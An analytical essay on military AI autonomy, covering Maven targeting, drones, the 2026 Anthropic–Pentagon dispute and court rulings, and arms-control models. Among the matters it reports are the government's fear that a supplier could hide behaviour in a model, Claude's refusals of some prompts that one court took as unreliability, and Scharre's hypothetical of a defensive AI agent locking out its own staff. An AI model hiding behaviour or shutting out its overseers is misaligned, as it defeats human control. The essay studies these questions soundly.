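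AI has changed American operations most clearly in staff work, where Palantir's Maven system helps find and process targets. An official quoted by Steckler said that image-recognition software raised the number processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Ten minutes of human review for each would take 57 hours a day, the work of about seven officers on eight-hour shifts. An army easily has enough staff to check targets at that pace, but these figures don't measure how carefully anyone checked them.

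Large purchases could still lead to more delegation later. The Army wants to make and buy millions of drones within two to three years. Ukrainian soldiers say a first-person-view pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, while the Army's new drone course lasts three weeks and runs six times a year. If drones arrive faster than competent pilots, commanders will want software that makes them easier to fly, and suppliers can install it on drones the Army already owns. Steckler expects many cheap drones under human control and far fewer large autonomous ones, because the large ones can carry better sensors and computers.

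Defense One goes further and calls keeping a person in the loop a "mathematical impossibility" with thousands of autonomous systems. That is too strong, because a fairly small team of reviewers could still check each target if the images reached them. But senators have noticed the mismatch between spending and rules. The Cipher Brief describes a hearing where Senator Joni Ernst asked if the Pentagon had formally reviewed whether its governance was keeping pace with DAWG's growth.

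### How China compares

China does not publish what it spends on uncrewed weapons, so outsiders cannot compare its spending with DAWG's $54 billion. Its military displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large undersea vehicles at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but observers can learn almost nothing from a parade about which decisions the software makes. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so they have no battlefield wreckage to examine, unlike in Ukraine.

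China's industrial lead is much better documented. Chinese companies hold over 80 per cent of the world's commercial drone market and 90 per cent of the American one, according to Steckler. Many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. Replicator was thus an attempt to match China's mass partly with Chinese parts, and a war would probably cut off their supply.

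The United States and its allies lead in the advanced chips that run autonomy software on board weapons. If that lead lasts, an American force with fewer machines has a reason to make each one more independent. China is preparing for such an opponent and is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. Because an opponent will keep looking for new ways to make American autonomous weapons fail, their unreliability will be a more lasting problem than ordinary engineering faults.

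China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, an apparently stricter position than American policy, but in 2022 it defined the weapons it considers unacceptable very narrowly. Such weapons are lethal, act without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon has to meet all five conditions, even the V2U would probably escape the ban, since nobody has reported that it teaches itself new behaviour.

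## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

When the Pentagon added Claude to its Maven targeting system, Anthropic, which makes the model, did not let military customers use it for lethal autonomous warfare. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor any American statute imposes that restriction. In 2026 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop the restriction. The company refused, and the government tried to shut it out of all federal and defence work. The dispute is the most direct test so far of whether a supplier can hold an armed force to a limit on autonomy that the law doesn't impose.

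### What Anthropic's terms allowed

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms gave military users more freedom than the public. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

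Anthropic's restriction was a narrow kind of tool-only limit. It didn't stop Claude from working as an agent in cyber operations, which Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover either. The forbidden use resembles unsupervised orchestration software. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) describes how Claude could classify an object as a military target, decide that it meets the criteria for attack and launch the strike. The restriction didn't affect a guidance module that follows a truck, since such a module doesn't need a model like Claude.

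Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the restriction. The military version, Claude Gov, runs on systems the company cannot see into, so if an officer had connected it to a weapon, Anthropic would probably have found out from a leak. The company also trains Claude to follow general principles, which can lead the model to refuse a request even if the contract allows it. The contract's limits are separate from those that come from training, but the government's case against Anthropic drew on both.

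### From "any lawful use" to the blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of these restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. According to the Arms Control Association, the order implied that the department would reassess its own earlier restraints.

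Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft contract language from December to early March. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. It is hard to reconcile treating Claude as too dangerous to buy with treating it as essential.

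Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal letter reached the company on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

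Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times the most the contract was worth in a year, about $100 million. A supplier deciding whether to refuse similar terms would have to consider such measures as well as the lost contract.

### Anthropic's argument: unreliable models and missing law

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic objected to using Claude for autonomous warfare because its training and testing had convinced it that Claude could not yet do the job reliably. Language models sometimes do things that neither their makers nor their users intended, and the danger grows when a model acts with little supervision.

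At the rate of American strikes early in the war with Iran, even a model that chose wrongly once in a hundred times would order three or four wrong strikes a day if nobody checked its choices. A developer has usually seen its model fail in more ways than any customer has, so its warning deserves some weight, as a crane maker's load limit does. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, so Anthropic was not asking for a permanent ban.

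Anthropic's argument that the law has gaps was mainly about surveillance. Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For instance, an agency may be able to obtain each of a million records legally, but the laws that allow this were written when nobody could combine all those records into a profile of every citizen.

The same argument works at least as well for weapons. No federal statute forbids autonomous weapons in general, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, as NSPM-11 has since ordered. The laws of war still apply, but they do not require a person to approve each attack. A supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" therefore agrees to nearly any autonomous weapon that passes the department's review.

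### The Pentagon's argument: who decides, and who can interfere

Military commanders answer to an elected president and to Congress, which writes the laws, while Anthropic's board is unelected. If each of the Pentagon's thousands of suppliers set its own policy on the use of force, officers would have to plan operations around all of them, and the policies could change whenever a company changed its leadership. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

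A restriction can also cause delay even if the supplier cannot enforce it, because officers and contractors must work out whether a planned use would break the contract. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A space-based interceptor could not wait for that call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the August ruling for Anthropic gave too little weight to uncertainty about which uses the contract allows. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the government.

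The Pentagon's other concern was sabotage. Michael's memo of 2 March warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. This ability would be a good reason to exclude a supplier, but the government offered no evidence that Anthropic had it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems.

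Government lawyers then argued, more plausibly, that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in a future version of Claude. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, but testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. But this concern applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

The remaining claim was that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted. The government's main example was an executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a contractor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic did not object to that use.

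### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and challenges under one of them go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March while the case continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the other law. The court was reluctant to manage military procurement "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts also reached opposite results in their final rulings.

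| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| The risk from Claude | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage it | Its built-in restrictions had already blocked some government tasks |
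| Outcome | Measures unlawful | Exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |

The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement, since an American company fits "any person" much more easily than "an adversary". But the judges also interpreted the same events differently. One of the blocked tasks appears to be from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude and the model refused some prompts. Judge Lin treated this as a customer-service problem that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix, while the D.C. Circuit saw refusals of this kind as support for the Pentagon's fear that Claude might not perform when needed.

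At a D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Anthropic's model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability is enough to justify the label, the Pentagon could also exclude any other maker of large language models it chose to distrust.

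Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had appeared by early December, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic still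 stood.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its limit on autonomous weapons. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her ruling lets it lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. The courts were deciding how severely the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, and neither ruling requires the Pentagon to accept such a limit.

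### The contract clauses of NSPM-11

In June, the White House issued NSPM-11, which turned much of the Pentagon's position into policy for national security agencies. Section 2(c) requires that no company be able to disable or alter an AI system without the government's approval. Section 3(b) directs agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate the policy, but allows waivers of up to a year.

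Section 2(c) would have changed little about Claude Gov, since Anthropic already had no way to alter it after delivery. It would matter more for models that a supplier runs in its own cloud, where the supplier can update the filters or cut off an account. The clause seems to require approval for such changes even when the supplier has found a dangerous fault. The supplier could still report the fault, but government officials would decide whether to act on it.

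Section 2(c) does not clearly prohibit terms like Anthropic's, because a contract term that forbids a use is different from a switch that stops it. But if a supplier could cancel its licence after a breach, and the model would then stop working, the government could reasonably call that a power to disable the system. For the Pentagon, the January order on "any lawful use" prohibits such terms.

The word "repeatedly" gives a company some protection against losing its contracts over a single disagreement. The waivers mainly protect the government. If soldiers depend on a model that nobody can replace quickly, an agency can keep using it for up to a year while it looks for another.

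### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The Pentagon already had other suppliers. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed before Anthropic's deadline to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified systems for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon.

OpenAI's published terms also allow all lawful purposes. They bar the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This forbids much less than Anthropic's similar-sounding restriction, because Directive 3000.09 does not require human control. OpenAI's clause therefore mostly repeats limits the Pentagon already sets for itself. It could still become useful if the Pentagon loosens the directive, because OpenAI said the contract holds the department to the rules in force at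 signing.

OpenAI also pointed to a practical limit on use, because its models would run only in the cloud, with the company's own safety filters, and not on computers aboard weapons. This would keep them off a drone like the V2U, which flies without any outside link, but it would not stop a model in a data centre from assigning targets to drones in radio contact. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI.

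Google signed a classified agreement in April that allows any lawful government purpose, according to The Information, a technology news site. The agreement reportedly states that the parties do not intend the system for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. That leaves the Pentagon to judge what oversight is appropriate. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Maven after staff protests, and other companies took over the work. In 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

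As far as the public can tell, the companies that replaced Anthropic kept some language about autonomous weapons in their contracts, but no firm prohibition beyond the government's own rules. The full contracts have not been released, and the companies may have negotiated further terms since.

### When a buyer can replace the supplier

A buyer will put up with a supplier's restriction as long as switching would cost more. Let V₁ be the value of the restricted model, V₂ the value of the best unrestricted alternative, S the cost of switching and L the cost of living with the restriction. The buyer has a reason to stay only if

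L < V₁ − V₂ + S

In February, S was large because Claude was already part of classified systems, including Maven. It then fell as the Pentagon prepared to stop using Claude. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the move was nearly complete. Replacing Claude thus took about seven months, slightly longer than the six that Trump and Hegseth had allowed.

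The restriction probably had little practical effect on the Pentagon. There is no public evidence that it planned to have Claude choose and attack targets by itself. Hegseth seems to have objected mainly to the principle that a supplier could forbid any lawful use, so L is more political than military. A slightly better model would not have overcome that objection.

Anthropic's technical lead did keep it some government business. Officials continued to discuss its newer model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it in April for work that Anthropic presented as defensive cybersecurity. That work involves neither forbidden use, so it shows only that parts of the government still wanted the company's products. In September, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration did not fully agree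 about Anthropic.

A private limit would be stronger if every capable supplier insisted on it, but that is difficult to achieve. If four suppliers each had an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing the Pentagon's terms, the chance that all four would refuse would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If each had a 50 per cent chance, it would be about 6 per cent. In reality the decisions are not independent, because a company that has watched a rival lose its contracts has more reason to accept. A formal agreement among competitors to refuse could also break antitrust law.

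A limit set by Congress would not have this weakness, because it would bind the armed forces even if they changed suppliers. Nor could the Pentagon object that a company was overruling elected officials. The Senate and House bills would face different obstacles, such as getting enough votes and checking compliance in classified programmes, and the Anthropic case is not evidence about either. The Pentagon's contract language would help, since its suppliers have agreed only to *lawful* uses. If Congress required a person to approve each attack, none of those contracts would permit an unapproved one, and nobody would have to renegotiate them.

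## What the cases share and which tool-only limits could hold

A law or treaty would bind armed forces whichever company supplied their AI, but governments would have to adopt it and then keep to it during a war. Whether they would do so depends on what they gain by delegating a decision to AI and what they could use instead.

| Case | Pressure to delegate | Decision delegated | How general the AI must be | Non-autonomous substitute | Control people keep |
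|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian strike drones | Jamming near the target | Steering the last stretch | Very narrow | Fibre-optic cable, up to about 50 km | Pilot picks the target |
| Russian V2Us and some Molniyas | Jamming, distance, shortage of pilots | Navigation and, it seems, which object to hit | Narrow | Satellite or relay links | Planner sets the place and the kind of target |
| Interceptors and ship guns | Speed and numbers | Final steering, and firing in automatic modes | Narrow | Piloted interceptors and fighters | A person approves the target, or watches and can stop the weapon |
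| Swarms | Too few pilots | Routes and who attacks what | Narrow | More pilots | A person approves targets, or only the mission |
| Orchestration software | Too many machines and reports | Which targets to propose and which weapons to assign | Fairly general | Larger staffs | Commander decides whether to strike |
| Undersea vehicles | No contact under water | Navigation, and for some mines the attack | Narrow | Surfacing to ask, or wire-guided torpedoes | Limits on area, time and type of target |
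| Space-based interceptors | About three minutes to hit a missile | Launching the interceptor | Narrow | More interceptors, to allow time for approval | Commanders decide when to arm them |
| Cyber defence | Seconds to minutes | Isolating machines, drafting fixes | Narrow for isolation, general for diagnosis and repair | More analysts | People approve steps that are hard to undo |
| Cyber attack | Too few skilled hackers | Most steps of an intrusion | General | Fewer intrusions, run by hand | People choose victims and approve each stage |

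Almost every case has a substitute that keeps a person in charge, so commanders are usually weighing the trade-offs between workable options. Only a few situations lack one, such as the last seconds of a missile's approach to a ship, a worm that doubles every few seconds, or a moving target that a weapon must find without a working communications link.

Militaries have not taken people out of decisions as quickly as the money and demand for autonomy might suggest. Replicator fell short for lack of working drones, and operators still chose the targets for most of the drones it delivered.

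### Narrow weapons and general agents

The maker of a weapon usually knows beforehand what its software will have to do, such as follow a truck or recognise the sound of a submarine. The owner makes such a weapon more autonomous by no longer requiring a person's approval. The software may need to recognise more kinds of object, but it doesn't need to plan a campaign or hold a conversation.

Hacking has no such fixed list of tasks. The skills that make an agent better at hacking, such as reading documentation and writing code, are useful for almost any office job, so demand for better cyber agents is also demand for better general agents.

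Orchestration software falls somewhere between the two. Matching a hundred drones to a hundred targets is a narrow problem that an auction algorithm can solve. Turning a commander's stated goal into a list of tasks is much harder to reduce to fixed rules, because it requires understanding the order and the situation.

This difference matters because people want tool-only limits for different reasons. Someone worried about civilians at a petrol station should care most about narrow drones that choose what to hit, while anyone who shares Aguirre's fear of losing control to AI should care more about the hacking agent, even if it never kills anybody.

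### Requiring approval of every action

The strict limit would rule out the cheapest machine in the table, a Ukrainian guidance module that steers for a few seconds without anyone approving each turn. Its maker claims two to four times as many hits for about 10 per cent more money, and no army under heavy jamming would give that up to comply with the limit.

A milder rule would require a person to choose every target. It would permit the module, but it would fail against a fast worm or a salvo of anti-ship missiles unless it exempted supervised defence and easily reversible steps inside one's own network. Even with those exemptions, it would forbid the later V2Us, the Harpy and CAPTOR. Many armies could accept that, though it would mean some missed attacks on moving targets. Russia apparently would not. Ukraine formally has such a rule, but according to its former defence minister, it was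 testing weapons in Crimea that would break it.

### Banning capable, general and autonomous systems

A ban on Aguirre's triple combination would still allow all narrow weapons, which would remove most of the military objections. This reasoning fails for cyber operations, because armed forces want to buy the kind of agent the ban is meant to prevent, one that can carry an intrusion from a stolen password to full control of a network.

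The damage is smaller if the rule lets the agent work as long as a person approves its main decisions. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic described, human review took about 3 to 5 per cent of the time, so it slowed the attackers little. Orchestration could work similarly. Aguirre expects developers to combine tools into larger systems that keep human oversight. A targeting system could consist of narrow programs with an officer between them, although outsiders could not tell whether the officer was still there.

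Aguirre's proposal would cap the computation that developers use both to train AI and to run it. Compliance would be easier to check than with any rule about drones, because large data centres are far easier to count than $70 modules, and inspectors could start from the few companies that make the specialised chips. The proposal's weak point is military data centres, since a cap that exempts them would not limit the AI that cyber commands run.

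### Civilian limits with a military exemption

The European Union's AI Act already has such an exemption. Article 2(3), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public body or a private company. The Act doesn't restrict AI to tools, but a European law that did would probably copy this wording.

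The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, which explains the exclusion, deals with systems that cross the line:

- If a police force adopts a system built for an army, the Act applies to the police use.
- If a company sells one system for both civilian and military purposes, the company must comply with the Act, but armed forces can still use the system outside it.
- If an army adopts a civilian system, with or without changes, the Act doesn't cover the army's use.

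An exemption of this kind can survive politically because it gives armed forces nothing to oppose, but it does little to keep AI a tool. Claude, a general model built mainly for civilian customers, became part of the Maven targeting system, and the European rules would have exempted that use. If a law with this exemption limited civilian models to tool-like behaviour, armed forces could still commission stronger ones for themselves, and outsiders would then be least able to inspect the most capable agents.

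A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, a German constitutional law site, argues that other laws may narrow the national security exception and that national security is hard to separate from public security. For example, a drone that watches a border for both smugglers and soldiers would be hard to classify.

Recital 24 justifies the military exclusion partly on the grounds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. International law has no specific rule on autonomous weapons, and the main attempt to write one has stalled. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports on the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. The campaign group Stop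 Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about 2 a.m. on the conference's last night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted the prohibitions and restrictions. A group of experts will now spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", but for at least two years the European exemption will refer to a body of law that has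 no specific rule on AI weapons.

### Allowing autonomy after review

Directive 3000.09 has lasted since 2012 largely because it forbids so little. It is the easiest of these limits for an army to accept, and it probably prevents some careless designs. But it does not keep cyber agents as tools, because it excludes them from its scope. It may also miss orchestration software if officials review only the drone that carries the explosive.

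Extending the review to both would close the gap in coverage, but owners could still use any approved weapon autonomously. Reviewers can therefore make delegation slower and safer, but the number of autonomous systems can keep growing as long as each one passes.

### When restraint is stable

A simple model helps explain why states might accept a limit on one kind of system and reject it on another. In the model, two rivals each decide whether to restrain or automate. If both restrain, each scores 0. Any state that automates loses c to accidents. If only one automates, it also gains a, and its rival loses l. If both automate, their advantages cancel and each scores −c.

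| One state's score | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 0 | −l |
| It automates | a − c | −c |

Restraint is the best answer to restraint if a is below c. Automation is the best answer to automation if l is above c.

If a = 3, c = 1 and l = 4, automating scores 2 instead of 0 against a restrained rival, and −1 instead of −4 against an automated one. Each state does better by automating whatever the other does, so both automate and end up with −1, though both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is close to what Gwern expects when agents compete with tools.

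If the accident penalty c rises to 3.5, automating against a restrained rival scores −0.5, so a state that trusts its rival has no reason to automate first. Against an automated rival, automating scores −3.5, still better than the −4 for restraint. Mutual restraint and mutual automation are now both stable outcomes.

Which of them the states reach depends on what they expect. If p is the probability that the rival automates, restraint is the better choice when

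p < (c − a) / (l − a)

With these numbers the threshold is 50 per cent. If c were 3.1, it would be 10 per cent, and a rumour about a secret programme might be enough to end the restraint.

A case moves from the first situation to the second when c rises above a. Cheaper substitutes lower a, because a measures the gain over the best alternative. Cheaper fibre would lower it for short-range drones, and more trained pilots would lower it for interceptors. Friendly fire raises c, and so does an ally closing its bases after an accident. Deaths among enemy civilians raise c only if they lead to prosecutions, sanctions or lost support for the government.

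Inspections mainly change p. They are valuable when restraint is one of two stable outcomes, because each side then needs only reassurance that the other is restrained. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that knows its rival is restrained still gains by automating, unless getting caught brings a penalty or a quick response.

In this model, if better testing cuts c from 3.5 to 2.5, a state that automates alone scores 0.5, so restraint stops being stable. Both states then automate and score −2.5, which is better than automating with unreliable weapons but worse than the 0 they would each get if both held back. A review like the Pentagon's can therefore make autonomous weapons both safer and more common.

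The two sides may also weigh accidents differently. If one has c = 1 and the other c = 3.5, the first automates whatever the other does, and the second then does better by automating too. One government that tolerates errors is therefore enough to end restraint on both sides. Russia's apparent willingness to send self-targeting drones at a city suggests that its c is low.

The model leaves out a good deal. Real governments can automate some decisions and leave others to people, they meet the same rivals repeatedly, and they rarely know any of these numbers. The model also treats the state as a single decision-maker, but the general who gains from a weapon may not be the official who answers for its mistakes.

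### Scharre's "battlefield singularity"

Paul Scharre thinks speed will push more of warfare into the first situation. In ChinaTalk's *AI and the Future of War*, he used Chinese scholars' term "battlefield singularity" for the point where combat moves faster than people can follow and armed forces must hand control to machines to stay effective.

In the October 2025 interview published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre starts from air defence, where machines have been able to fire on their own since the 1980s. He expects that small area of machine control to grow over several decades until thousands of drones on each side are reacting to one another along a whole front. Commanders would be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to step in during play. He recalls Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary, asking how the United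 States would respond if its competitors turned to "Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster. The United States would then be in the position of the careful state in the model, which follows a careless rival because losing is worse than having accidents.

The cases support only part of this. Speed alone rules out human approval for a fast worm or the last seconds of missile defence. Elsewhere, jamming and the shortage of pilots usually matter more than speed, and both have other remedies. Vehicles and drones also often need minutes to reach each other, however quickly software plans the attack. Cyber operations don't have this delay, and Scharre expects AI to change them much faster than physical combat.

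His estimate of several decades is uncertain too. In the same interview, he said that things he had expected by about 2040 were already happening, though he was talking about AI in general, and he thinks military adoption is the slower step.

Scharre calls a total ban on autonomous weapons "just not realistic", since no major military power supports one. China says it does, but it defines the weapons so narrowly that its ban would cover almost nothing. He also thinks campaigners would need a very strong case to tell Ukraine not to use weapons that might help it survive.

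Instead he suggests banning autonomous weapons that target people, while allowing those that target tanks, ships or radars. He argues that armies have less need for weapons that target people, because people move slowly enough for an operator to keep up. Soldiers can escape a weapon that targets tanks by abandoning the tank, but they "can't stop being a person", so someone who wants to surrender has no way to stop being a target. He also says the public finds weapons that target people more disturbing.

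This is probably the most promising narrow ban, though the war in Ukraine makes it harder to achieve. Scharre concedes that drones there hunt individual soldiers under heavy jamming, which gives armies a reason to automate. The ban would also fail to prevent some of the deaths it is meant to stop. For example, the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was probably searching for a propane tank.

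He also proposes two ways to keep accidents from growing into wars. One is an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. He intends it for tense periods of peace and doesn't expect it to hold in wartime.

The other is a set of human circuit breakers. An autonomous system would work within fixed bounds and could go past them only if a person authorized it. For example, a swarm might stop after 20 attacks until an officer renewed its orders. If its recognition software started mistaking buses for troop carriers, the swarm would make at most 20 wrong attacks before stopping.

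Circuit breakers are less powerful in war than on a stock exchange, because an exchange can halt every trader at once. A military breaker halts only its owner's weapons, which leaves the owner exposed to enemy fire during each pause. An enemy who learned the limit could also use up the 20 attacks with decoys. Breakers should therefore work well against a state's own malfunctions, but much less well when two sides' systems provoke each other, unless both sides have installed breakers.

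### Why commanders want control

Commanders have their own reasons to resist the trend toward autonomy. Scharre says senior American officers generally talk as if a person must stay in the loop, although official policy doesn't require it. The Chinese officers he has met were sceptical of AI and wanted people "on the loop", or "above the loop" in some translations, even though he often hears in Washington that China will automate more readily because its leaders don't trust their own people. A leadership that insists on control from the top has little reason to want autonomous weapons.

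Control matters most to commanders when a mistake could start or widen a war. Scharre points out that an officer can act sensibly on an order as vague as "defend yourself, but don't start a war." His best example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov knew the satellites were new and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the radar crews, who saw nothing, and reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds of a real attack at about even.

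Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, replied that a modern language model could also know the stakes and reason about why anyone would launch only five missiles. That is a fair objection to comparing Petrov with a program from 1983, but the model would still be hard to test, since nobody has examples of a real surprise nuclear attack to check it against. People also see attacks where there are none, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

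The Pentagon's refusal to field LOCAAS is stronger evidence than what officers say, because defence leaders gave up a weapon that had passed its tests. But they did so in peacetime, and Scharre expects battlefield results to settle how far armies automate.

Caution can also put a side at a disadvantage. Scharre expects network defenders to hesitate more than attackers before releasing an intelligent agent, because it would be inside their own systems and might identify the staff as the weak point and lock them out. He similarly worries that the Chinese military might field unreliable weapons because it feels behind or because Xi Jinping orders it to.

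### Lasers, gas and landmines

States have given up useful weapons before. In 1995 they added a protocol on blinding lasers to the same UN convention whose members failed to agree on autonomous weapons in 2026. The protocol bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined. It succeeded partly because armies gave up little. They kept lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and dazzling sensors, and few had deployed the blinding kind.

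The main European powers accepted an 1899 declaration against projectiles whose only purpose was to spread harmful gas, but they still used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war, and in the Second World War Britain, Germany and the United States held large stocks that they never used in battle against one another. Each expected retaliation, and gas masks made the weapons less effective. Japan did use gas in China, which could not retaliate in kind. In the model's terms, protection lowered *a* and the threat of retaliation raised the penalty for moving first.

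The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention went further by banning possession and sending inspectors, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, so inspections didn't stop every violation. Still, inspectors can look for factories, shells and chemical traces, while a software update that lets a drone choose its own target leaves no similar evidence.

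The landmine treaty comes closest to a tool-only limit. It bans anti-personnel mines that explode when a person comes near or touches them, but allows mines that an operator sets off, so a human must decide to set off each anti-personnel mine. It does not ban anti-vehicle mines, and Scharre wants to draw roughly the same line for autonomous weapons.

Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) explains how supporters of a mine ban bypassed the consensus rule. Talks under the UN convention had produced only modest limits on mines, so in October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return in fourteen months and sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it. Since then, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, totalling more than 55 million mines. The United States, China and Russia never joined. Global Rift says that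 even the major holdouts largely avoided the weapon for years, but this is too generous to Russia, which laid mines in Chechnya.

Løvold concludes that states serious about limiting autonomous weapons will now have to work outside the UN convention too. The 98 states that are at least open to binding rules could follow Canada's example, but if the main producers didn't join, the rules would mostly restrain the 98 states themselves.

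The landmine treaty has since lost the members that felt most threatened. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) reports that Finland wants a million new landmines.

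Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty delays withdrawal by a country at war until the fighting ends. It instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty doesn't allow. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the annual Landmine Monitor found new Ukrainian use of mines, along with use by Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran.

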